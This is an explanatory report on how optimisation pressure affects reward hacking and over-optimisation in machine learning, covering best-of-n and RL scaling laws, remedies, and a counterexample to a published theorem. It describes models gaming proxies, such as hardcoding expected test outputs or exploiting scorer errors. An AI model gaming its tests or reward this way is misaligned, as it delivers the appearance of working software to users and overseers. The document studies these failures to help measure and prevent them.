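# Non-monotonic responses to optimisation pressure in machine learning: when moderate pressure is riskier than strong pressure

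## What is optimisation pressure, and what does a non-monotonic response look like?

Optimisation pressure, in machine learning, is how hard a training or selection process pushes a system towards a high score on some measurable objective. Picking the better of two answers applies a little pressure, while thousands of rounds of training against the same score apply a lot. Developers increase the pressure because this usually improves the product, but the score is seldom exactly what they want. As pressure increases, unwanted behaviour can grow and then shrink, and quality can too. A response that changes direction in this way is non-monotonic. Moderate pressure is the worst choice if harm peaks there, and the best choice if quality does.

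The worry about scores comes from Goodhart's law in economics, which is roughly that a statistic stops being a reliable guide once people have a reason to push it up. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams, where marks track knowledge well enough until students want high marks so badly that some cheat.

### Proxy and aim

Suppose a developer wants a coding model to write a small database program that works well in real use. Nobody can check that directly for thousands of candidate programs, so the developer writes unit tests, which are short automatic checks that each run one piece of the program and compare its output with the right answer. The share of tests passed is the proxy reward, the measurable score that the process optimises. How well the program works for its users is the true reward, which is what the developer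 wants and the tests only approximate.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, builds this split into its set-up. The agent sees tests that each cover one feature, such as selecting rows, joining tables or grouping results in a database. Hidden tests combine those features as a real query would, but require nothing beyond the written specification. The benchmark measures reward hacking, which means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the designers' aim, by subtracting the pass rate on the hidden tests from the pass rate on the visible ones. This measure is somewhat broad, because a program whose features work but are connected incorrectly produces the same gap as a program written to fool the tests.

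Other researchers look at the behaviour itself. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when training rewards misbehaviour, the rubric for coding tasks defines a hack as an answer that hardcodes the tests (writes the expected outputs straight into the program) or passes them in any other way without solving the task. The problem also occurs outside language models. OpenAI's post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The trained agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same three targets, and never finished the race.

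Reward hacking is easy to confuse with over-optimisation, and some authors define the two identically. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a formal definition of hacking under which optimising the proxy must lower the true reward. That condition is more useful for defining over-optimisation, which is optimising a proxy past the point where true reward starts to fall. Suppose more training raises a model's pass rate on visible tests from 60% to 100% and on hidden tests from 50% to 70%. The gap has tripled from 10 points to 30, and some of the new score may well come from hacks, but the software is better than before. Over-optimisation begins only if further training lowers the hidden pass rate, for example to 65%.

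Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes as memorising training examples. A model can over-optimise without memorising anything, because the score itself is flawed. More tests of the same narrow kind would not help.

### Three ways of applying pressure

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and each answer it gives is a random draw from that distribution. Developers usually begin with a model trained on a large body of text (the starting model) and shift its distribution towards answers they prefer.

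Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a narrower body of material. In supervised fine-tuning, people supply example answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, its internal numerical settings, to make similar answers more probable.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can be a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, or a mechanical check, such as the unit tests and maths checkers that Wang and colleagues list. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating reinforcement learning from human preferences as supervised fine-tuning with a different formula. Unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the model keeps learning from its own latest output. As that output changes, the scorer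 has to grade answers less and less like the ones it was built to judge, and the model can raise its score by exploiting the scorer's mistakes.

In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n answers from the starting model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The model's weights don't change. With n = 100 and unit tests as the proxy, the developer generates 100 programs and ships the one that passes the most tests.

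### Measuring the pressure

For best-of-n, the natural measure of optimisation pressure is n. For training runs, it is often the number of training steps, each of which updates the weights once.

A third option is to measure pressure by how weakly the model is regularised. Regularisation is any term in the training objective that discourages extreme solutions, commonly a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Karwowski and colleagues define optimisation pressure as e^(−α), where α is the regularisation strength, so pressure is near 0 when regularisation is very strong and near 1 when it has almost vanished. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) instead sets a hard limit on how far the model can move from where it started, and the optimiser can raise the proxy by any amount within that limit.

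That distance is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which measures how far an optimised model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. It is calculated by dividing each answer's probability under the optimised model by its probability under the starting model, taking the natural logarithm, and averaging the results over the optimised model's answers. The unit is the nat, and two identical models are 0 nats apart. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, which treats KL divergence as the amount of optimisation done, gives a formula for a special case. If the process only discards answers outside some favoured set, the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the starting model's answer falls in that set. Keeping only the top tenth of answers therefore gives a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

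Best-of-n is a softer version of keeping the top slice, and its KL divergence has a neat formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

We can rank the starting model's answers by proxy reward, giving each a proxy rank u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale, so its rank has density 1. The best of n answers falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of these densities over winning answers, which is ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). For winners, the average of ln u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

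| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence in nats | Average proxy rank of the answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.999 |

Going from 1 draw to 10 adds 1.40 nats, and each further tenfold increase adds a little over 2. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws, as OpenAI notes, so developers who want heavy pressure usually use reinforcement learning instead.

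The derivation assumed that no two answers tie, but tests routinely produce ties. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, and is close to it only when repeated answers are unlikely. In their counterexample, which fits the coding case well, the only outcomes are pass and fail, each with probability one half, and the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. Ten draws already contain a pass 99.9% of the time, so increasing n to a thousand changes almost nothing, although the formula rises from 1.40 to 5.91 nats.

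### Why the choice of measure matters

A curve that turns on one measure of pressure may not turn on another if the two measures put the same systems in a different order. If the measures always rise together, switching between them stretches or squeezes the curve but cannot add or remove a peak. For example, in best-of-n with no ties, a curve that turns at n = 100 also turns at a KL divergence of 3.62 nats.

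Three invented training runs show how a peak can depend on the measure of pressure. The first lasts 1,000 steps, ends at a KL divergence of 2 nats from the starting model and produces hacks in 2% of its programs. The second lasts 2,000 steps under a weak penalty, ends at 12 nats and produces hacks in 10%. The third lasts 4,000 steps under a strong penalty, ends at 5 nats and produces hacks in 4%. Plotted against steps, the hacking rate rises from 2% to 10% and then falls to 4%. Plotted against KL divergence, it rises throughout, from 2% to 4% to 10%.

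KL divergence is not necessarily a better axis either. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, advise against using it to compare different methods. It grows roughly with the logarithm of n in best-of-n sampling, but roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Changes that the scorer ignores, such as different punctuation, can also increase KL divergence without raising the score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and barely increase KL divergence. Gao et al. mention the proxy reward as another possible measure, since the process directly optimises it.

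An experiment can also miss a turn in the curve if it covers too narrow a range of pressure. Under the formula, a best-of-n experiment that stops at 1,000 draws reaches 5.91 nats. If the curve turns at 8 nats, the experiment will show only a steady trend.

Using model size or general capability as a stand-in for pressure is even looser. Capability is what a system can do, while pressure is how hard some process has pushed it towards a particular score. A very large model that answers once, with no further training against the unit tests, has been under no pressure from those tests, whereas a small model may have been trained against them for a million steps. Capability and pressure do interact, since a more capable model may find both better solutions and cleverer hacks at the same pressure. Models of different sizes also tend to differ in training data, safety training and much else, so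 a peak across a family of models can't be attributed to pressure without further evidence.

### Benefit peaks and harm peaks

A relationship is monotonic if, as pressure rises, the quantity of interest either never falls or never rises. A curve that climbs to a plateau is therefore still monotonic. A non-monotonic relationship rises over some range of pressure and falls over another. Showing this takes at least three levels of pressure, with the quantity at the middle level either higher or lower than at both neighbours, so comparing only "light" with "heavy" training is not enough.

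Two non-monotonic patterns matter for safety, and on a graph they look the same: a hump. What differs is the quantity on the vertical axis. A benefit peak is the pattern in which true reward is highest at intermediate pressure. A harm peak is the pattern in which undesired behaviour is most frequent or most severe at intermediate pressure. With invented figures for the coding example:

| Pattern | Quantity measured | Weak pressure | Moderate pressure | Strong pressure |
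|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit peak | Programs that work in real use | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| Harm peak | Programs that cheat the tests | 2% | 12% | 4% |

Moderate pressure is the best setting in the first pattern and the worst in the second. Studies of over-optimised reward models describe the first pattern. Their humped curves support a warning about strong pressure, but readers could easily mistake this for a warning about moderate pressure.

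One system could show both patterns and produce both rows of the table. At moderate pressure, 70% of its programs would work, 12% would cheat and the remaining 18% would fail without cheating. Which setting is preferable then depends on how bad the cheating is, which an average score for working software does not measure.

### Capability, propensity and severity

"Undesired behaviour" covers several things. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, separates capabilities, the tasks a model can complete, from propensities, the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them. Propensity thus concerns how often a system does something harmful rather than whether it can. A model may be able to rewrite a test file but almost never do it. *PropensityBench* (2025) treats propensity as a separate axis of evaluation, and regulators have begun to do the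 same. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, AI developers are expected under the EU's code of practice to examine propensities as well as capabilities when they look for sources of risk.

Capability and propensity also affect success differently as they increase. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models success on a task as never falling with more capability, but often requiring a propensity within an ideal band. In one of its examples, a system chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), but a reckless system takes the long shot and an over-cautious one takes the sure $10. If training steadily made an over-cautious system bolder, its success on this question would rise and then fall, producing a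 benefit peak even though the propensity only increased. For cheating on tests, the ideal propensity is zero.

Severity, the damage done when the behaviour occurs, is the remaining ingredient. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the definitions in the EU's AI Act, gives risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For a single kind of behaviour, this comes to

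expected harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × severity

where the first factor reflects propensity and the second capability. A peak in one factor need not be a peak in the product. Suppose that at moderate pressure a coding model tries to cheat the tests on 12% of tasks, half of the attempts get through, and each one costs ten hours of repairs. The expected cost is 0.6 hours per task. At strong pressure it tries on only 4% of tasks, but 90% of attempts get through, and they sit deeper in the program and cost fifty hours each. The expected cost is now 1.8 hours. Attempts have fallen by two-thirds while expected harm has tripled, so a study that counted only attempts would report a harm peak at moderate pressure and miss that strong pressure was the more costly setting.

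## Why do over-optimisation studies find strong pressure worse than moderate pressure?

The best-known humped curves in this field plot true reward, which rises under moderate pressure and falls under strong pressure because the proxy's scores are fairly accurate for ordinary answers but inaccurate for extreme ones. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022. In most later work, researchers either fit their equations to other training methods or try to explain the fall.

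### An artificial judge

Measuring true reward throughout an optimisation run would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) in place of people, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this "gold" reward model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They held back a tenth of the pairs for checking and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score as they went.

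Both scores rose at first. Then the gold score began to fall while the proxy score kept rising, and this happened sooner when the proxy was small.

The average scores change smoothly, but results on single questions can jump. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Among 100 it was a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. Among 30,000 it was a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. Most people would prefer the sponge, so the gold model is itself only a proxy for human judgement. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because the experiment captures the small proxy's errors relative to the gold model but not the gold model's errors relative to people.

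### Where the curves peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R the gold reward, counted from zero at the start. The curves that fitted best were:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α determines how quickly true reward rises at first, and β determines how strongly it later declines. Both depend on the proxy, including its size and training data.

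The best-of-n curve is a parabola with slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β). Gao and colleagues show their fitted constants only as points on graphs, so this example uses α = 1 and β = 0.25 for illustration. True reward then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 draws. It is 0.83 at 10 draws, 0.95 at 1,000 and 0.66 at 60,000, and it returns to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million draws. In this example, using seven times the best n loses only about 5% of the gain, because KL divergence grows so slowly with n.

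For reinforcement learning, the slope of true reward is α − β − β ln d. True reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β times that distance. It returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, because its slope becomes infinite there.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n equation when they had data for up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), then tested it by extending the experiment to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats). The new points fell close to the predicted curve. For reinforcement learning, they used a weaker check, fitting the curve to the early part of the data and seeing whether it extended to the rest.

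A larger proxy had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. The size of the language model being optimised mattered less than the researchers expected. They compared only two sizes, and the 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and that the equations may not hold for models that can.

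*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also tested the standard safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning. True reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the run earlier. At any given distance, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no more true reward. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

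### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods train the language model on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. Training makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the starting model. Because there is no separate reward model to exploit, any over-optimisation in these methods must have another cause.

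Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, still found over-optimisation. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three direct methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summary beat the reference summary. This win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Under loose constraints, the models typically did best after seeing a quarter of the training data, then got worse.

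The smallest model moved much further from its starting point under the same constraint and began to over-optimise almost at once. The largest model trained with IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two answers, showed little or no decline. These results probably don't conflict with the earlier finding that model size hardly matters, because Gao and colleagues held the proxy fixed while they changed the language model. In a direct method, the same network is both the language model and the proxy, so a small language model is also a small proxy.

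The reinforcement learning equation above fitted these win rates with half the error of a parabola in KL divergence. The best-of-n equation, a parabola in d, did about as well. The data support a hump much more firmly than they support any particular formula for it.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to preference data that constrain the model too little. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, equally likely at the start, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. DPO's training loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally probable. This is true of a model that splits its answers evenly between A and B, but also of one that always answers C, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial task, all three methods shifted a good deal of probability onto sequences missing from the data.

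### Preference data and the height of the peak

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding a clean law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. They model true reward as normally distributed across answers, with standard deviation σ. Given M comparisons and a KL limit of K nats, they prove that the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

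σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm of the relevant data, a looser limit adds nothing to the bound. Their advice is to let the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the data. A tighter limit wastes what the comparisons could teach, and a looser one leaves room to exploit the proxy's mistakes.

Under this law, the achievable gain grows very slowly with data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the logarithm, from 6.4 to 12.6, which raises the gain by about 40% if we ignore the constants. The experiments covered the same range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues took the highest average gold reward over best-of-n runs of up to 8,192 draws. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a curve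 in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve in ln M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, but the square root fit better for the two larger proxies. Since 8,192 draws is only about 8 nats, the runs with the most data may have stopped short of their peak.

A KL limit that suited one project may therefore be too loose for another with less data. The theory explains why gains run out, but not why true reward then falls. In the proof, the proxy equals the expected true reward given all the comparisons. Any process that raises such a proxy raises expected true reward by the same amount, so extra pressure leads to a plateau at worst. A decline requires a proxy that is overconfident about answers for which there is little evidence. The experiments also use no human judges, and they select or reweight existing answers without training a new model.

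### Why true reward turns down

A formula from Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, helps to separate the causes. Suppose a developer maximises proxy reward minus λ times KL divergence, and finds the best solution. A small λ then means strong pressure. The gain in true reward equals a covariance, calculated over the starting model's answers:

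gain = Cov(true reward, w), where w = e^(proxy/λ) / average of e^(proxy/λ)

The weight w is the factor by which optimisation multiplies an answer's probability. When λ is large, w is close to 1 + (proxy − average proxy)/λ, and the gain in true reward is roughly Cov(true reward, proxy)/λ. This is positive whenever the proxy and true reward are positively correlated across ordinary answers. When λ is tiny, almost all the weight is on the few answers with the highest proxy scores, so only their quality matters, and the correlation across ordinary answers no longer ensures a gain.

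These top answers tend to disappoint even when the proxy has no systematic flaw. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent random error. The highest scorer among many has probably had good luck as well as good quality, so its score overstates its quality. Economists know this effect from auctions as the winner's curse. If quality and error are both normally distributed and errors average zero, then

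expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

With equal variances, answers that score 4 points above average are truly better by 2 points on average, and those that score 6 points above are better by 3. The shortfall grows from 2 points to 3, but quality still rises. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of error alone can never make quality rise and then fall. It only makes the true gains smaller than the proxy gains, so any decline in quality must have another cause.

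The main expected cause in these studies is that strong pressure moves a model away from the kinds of answers on which the proxy was trained. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy may reward length without limit, even when more text makes an answer worse. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are mediocre, with a proxy score and true reward of 0, and another 9.9% are good, with 1 on both. The remaining 0.1% are long, polished and wrong, with a proxy score of 2 and a true reward of −1. If the proxy was trained on a few hundred answers, most likely none of them were of this last kind.

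| Answers drawn (n) | Average true reward | Chance that a polished wrong answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.0% |
| 38 | 0.91 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 0.81 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | −0.26 | 63% |

Up to 38 draws, extra answers mostly help to find a good one. Beyond that, the pool nearly always contains a good answer already, so more draws mostly raise the chance of drawing a polished but wrong one.

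True reward can also fall when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors, though rare, are far more common than under a normal distribution. A huge proxy score is then much more likely to come from a huge error than from exceptional quality. If the errors are unrelated to quality, extreme pressure selects an essentially random answer that has a large error in its favour, and true reward falls back towards its starting level.

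KL limits do little against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose errors of size s or more occur with probability 1/s². If 1% of a model's answers have errors of at least 1,000, its average proxy reward rises by 10 or more, but its KL divergence from the original model can be as low as about 0.08 nats. With errors of at least a million, the proxy reward rises by 10,000 or more, for a divergence of only about 0.22 nats. True reward hardly changes in either case. Whether real reward models have such heavy-tailed errors is an empirical question. Gao and colleagues note only that normal, independent error cannot fully explain their falling curves.

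### A geometric account

Karwowski and colleagues explain the turn differently, for agents in small artificial worlds such as grids. They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. These frequencies can be treated as coordinates, so that each possible behaviour is a point and all the points together fill a solid with flat faces. Total reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. Training moves the agent in the proxy's direction until it hits a face of the solid, then along that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest.

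A hypothetical support chatbot shows the effect in two dimensions. It earns one point of proxy reward for each unit of problems solved and one for each unit of reply length. Its users gain one point per unit of problems solved but lose half a point per unit of length. Training starts at zero on both and raises them equally. After one unit of each, no problems are left to solve, and users are 0.5 points better off. Training can then raise the proxy only by lengthening replies, say to a maximum of three units, which leaves users 0.5 points worse off than at the start. The proxy and the users' interests stayed the same throughout, but the limit on problems solved changed the direction of training, and the new direction happened to be bad for users.

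If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the first stretch of training raises true reward. Each later change of direction in training may lower it, and the risk is greater when the angle is wide. Across 30,400 data points, Karwowski and colleagues saw true reward drop from an earlier peak in 19.3% of their experiments. That share depends on the environments they chose and on their proxies, which blended the true reward with a random one. Over-optimisation is therefore common in such environments, but strong pressure is often harmless.

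If the developer knows that the angle is at most θ, the geometry suggests stopping training once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector. In the chatbot example, the angle is about 72 degrees, so the threshold is 1.34. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance in the first stretch and only 1.00 in the second, so the rule stops training at the corner. If the developer wrongly assumed an angle of 30 degrees, the threshold would be 0.71 and training would continue through the second stretch to its bad endpoint.

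With a correct bound on the angle, the rule prevented the drop in every experiment that Karwowski and colleagues ran, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule has to stop optimisation as soon as any true reward within the angle might start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. If users of the chatbot in fact gained 0.2 points per unit of length, the same rule would stop at 1.2 points when 1.6 were available, a loss of a quarter. Early stopping of this kind makes sense mainly where a fall in true reward would be much worse than a missed gain.

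### Improving the proxy, or trusting it less

Other remedies are meant to move the peak further out. One is to keep collecting judgements on the model's latest answers and retrain the proxy on them. Gao and colleagues estimate from their reinforcement learning equation that k rounds of this add β × d × ln k to the final gold reward. They assumed, without testing, that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances from each round add together.

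Another approach is to average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from using a proxy grows with the size of its errors and the strength of the optimisation pressure. Under fairly mild assumptions, averaging n reward models shrinks the gap between the result and the ideal at a rate of 1/√n, so using four times as many models halves the gap. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share, such as a bias towards long answers.

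A more selective remedy is pessimism, which means marking an answer down when its score is uncertain. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for best-of-n. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions are poor on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward model's score. They tried this with a 3-billion-parameter language model and up to 512 draws:

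| Test | Method of selection | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | Reward model alone | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| School maths problems | Reward model with caution | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks | Reward model alone | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks | Reward model with caution | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks | Caution alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |

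On the school maths problems, the correction removed most of the fall and also raised the peak. On the mixed reasoning tasks, which were unlike anything the second network had trained on, the best policy was to ignore the reward model's score and pick the most typical answer. This suggests that the score was doing more harm than good. The strength of the correction also matters. On the maths problems, a weight of 0.8 on caution gave 81.0% at 512 draws, compared with 72.5% for a weight of 0.2 and 79.8% for caution alone. These results cover only one small language model, and mostly one reward model that was prone to this failure.

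### Best-of-n in robots

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, studied the same problem in simulated robots and counted safety violations as well as successes. Their robot model takes camera images and a written instruction, and proposes short sequences of movements. A simulator predicts the outcome of each proposal, and the robot carries out the one with the best predicted mix of progress and safety. The researchers added known errors to this simulator, such as noise in the positions of objects, and varied the number of proposals from 1 to 75.

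Across all 60 tasks, more proposals still helped a little. The share of episodes completed safely rose from 43.8% to 47.0%, and the share with a violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, the shares were 49.8% and 4.5%, so the simulator's errors removed much of the benefit but didn't reverse it.

The paper also reports reversals in single tasks and groups of tasks that the researchers picked because they showed the effect. In one group of tasks near people, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 proposals to 70% at 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. With 50 episodes at each setting, the drop in safe completion is only six episodes, which could easily be chance. In a group of obstacle tasks, violations rose from 4% at 30 proposals to 16% at 50, then fell partway back at 75. This apparent small peak in harm rests on a handful of episodes from a selected group.

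The analysis of single decisions is more informative. Khattar and colleagues counted unsafe movements that the simulator had passed as safe. With noisy positions and a rule that picked only movements predicted to be safe, the number of decisions with such a mistake rose from 95 at 5 proposals to 161 at 75. With the two errors in the simulated physics, the counts rose from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42. More search turned up more movements that looked safe but were not, just as more draws turned up more polished wrong answers in the invented example above. Total violations could still fall because the simulator also caught many dangerous movements.

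They also tried a softer form of selection, which usually picks a high-scoring movement but not always the top one. Under the two physics errors, with 75 proposals, moderately sharp selection gave 52% to 53% safe completion, compared with about 48% for always picking the top-scoring movement. Very soft selection lost most of the gain.

### Which peak the evidence supports

Moderate pressure gave the best summaries, the highest gold scores and the most correct answers. These results are evidence that benefits peak at moderate pressure, the opposite of the claim that moderate pressure is the most dangerous.

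These studies are weaker evidence about harm, because most of them never counted harmful behaviour. A falling gold score could reflect more frequent hacks, worse hacks or duller answers. The measures closest to a count of harm mostly rise with pressure. The gap between proxy and gold scores kept widening past the peak, and the number of unsafe movements that the robots' simulator missed kept rising. The results for the softer selection rule even suggest that harm is lowest, rather than highest, at moderate pressure. Under one of the physics errors, violations were 10.3% with no selection, 5.2% with moderately sharp selection and 7.8% with the sharpest. This evidence is thin because it compares 600 episodes per setting and reports the best of several degrees of sharpness.

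The invented example shows why one pattern can easily occur without the other. Average true reward peaks at 38 draws, while the chance of a polished wrong answer only rises, from 0.1% to 63%, because no answer has a higher proxy score than the wrong one. For harm to peak at moderate pressure, stronger pressure would have to find harmless answers with even higher proxy scores. A theorem on turning points gives the exact condition.

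## When can moderate pressure be worse than strong pressure, in theory?

In theory, moderate pressure is the worst setting when harmful answers score well but harmless answers score best. Moderate selection then favours the harmful answers, while stronger selection replaces them with the higher-scoring harmless ones. This effect is easiest to state exactly for best-of-n sampling, because n affects only which answer the developer keeps.

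*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies how expected true reward changes with pressure in best-of-n and similar methods. It starts from the density derived earlier, n·uⁿ⁻¹, for the proxy rank u of the best of n answers. Expected true reward after selection is the average of r(u) under that density, where r(u) is the average true reward of answers at rank u. A single draw weights every rank equally, but with n draws the winner typically comes from roughly the top 1/n of the model's answers, so raising n makes the average depend increasingly on r(u) near u = 1.

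They conclude that expected true reward can follow only four shapes, and offer a test for telling which one applies, based on the slope of r(u) at the lowest and highest ranks:

| Name in the paper | True reward as pressure rises | Harm, if harm is the opposite of true reward | Slope of r at rank 0 and at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Falls | ≥ 0 and ≥ 0 |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | Falls, then rises | > 0 and < 0 |
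| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | Rises, then falls | < 0 and > 0 |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Rises | ≤ 0 and ≤ 0 |

In this table, "reward hacking" names a curve, the benefit peak, rather than a behaviour. "Reward grokking" is named after a different phenomenon, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. The shape matters here because a dip in true reward at moderate pressure becomes a harm peak when the curve is inverted to show harm.

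### A harm peak worked through

The example calculation, counterexamples and short proof below are original to this report and do not come from Khalaf and colleagues.

Suppose that answers at proxy rank u cause, on average, harm of

h(u) = u⁹(1 − u)/0.0387

Dividing by 0.0387 scales the harm so that its maximum, at u = 0.9, is 1. The median answer causes harm of 0.03. Harm is 0.81 at rank 0.95 and 0.24 at rank 0.99, and it falls to zero at the top. A coding model could have a curve like this if its weak programs fail, its fairly high scorers mostly cheat the tests, and its best programs solve the task.

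To find expected harm under best-of-n, we multiply h(u) by the density and integrate from 0 to 1:

expected harm = (n/0.0387) × (1/(n + 9) − 1/(n + 10)) = n/((n + 9)(n + 10)) ÷ 0.0387

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence in nats | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.03 |

Harm peaks at n = √90, or about 9.5, so 9 and 10 draws tie for the worst setting. The peak is 0.68 rather than 1 because the winners of ten draws vary in rank, and many miss the worst region. Replacing n with 90/n leaves expected harm unchanged, so 3 draws are as harmful as 30, and 1 draw is as harmful as 90. Selecting from 2 to 89 draws therefore does more harm than picking an answer at random, and selection reduces harm only beyond 90 draws.

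Now let h(u) measure benefit instead, for example the share of answers at each rank that users find helpful. The numbers stay the same, but they now describe over-optimisation. Ten draws are best, and a thousand draws lose almost all the benefit. The average proxy rank of the winner climbs from 0.5 towards 1 in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring harm itself.

### Can the curve turn more than once?

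Under Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem, expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout as pressure increases or reverses exactly once. The theorem applies to any bounded true reward and any selection method that meets two conditions. First, more pressure must always shift the odds towards higher-ranked answers. Second, the score function, which is the rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with pressure, must increase with rank. For best-of-n, the score function is 1/n + ln u, which increases with rank u, so both conditions hold.

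If that were right, it would be very useful for safety, because a developer who saw harm start to fall would know that more optimisation pressure could never make it rise again.

The claim is false as stated, and adding a second bump to the harm curve is enough to disprove it. One such bump is u⁹⁹⁹(1 − u)/0.000368, which peaks at 1 when u = 0.999. The sum of this bump and h(u) stays between 0 and about 1.03, so it meets all the theorem's conditions for a true reward.

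| Answers drawn (n) | Expected harm, one bump | Expected harm, two bumps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.23 |

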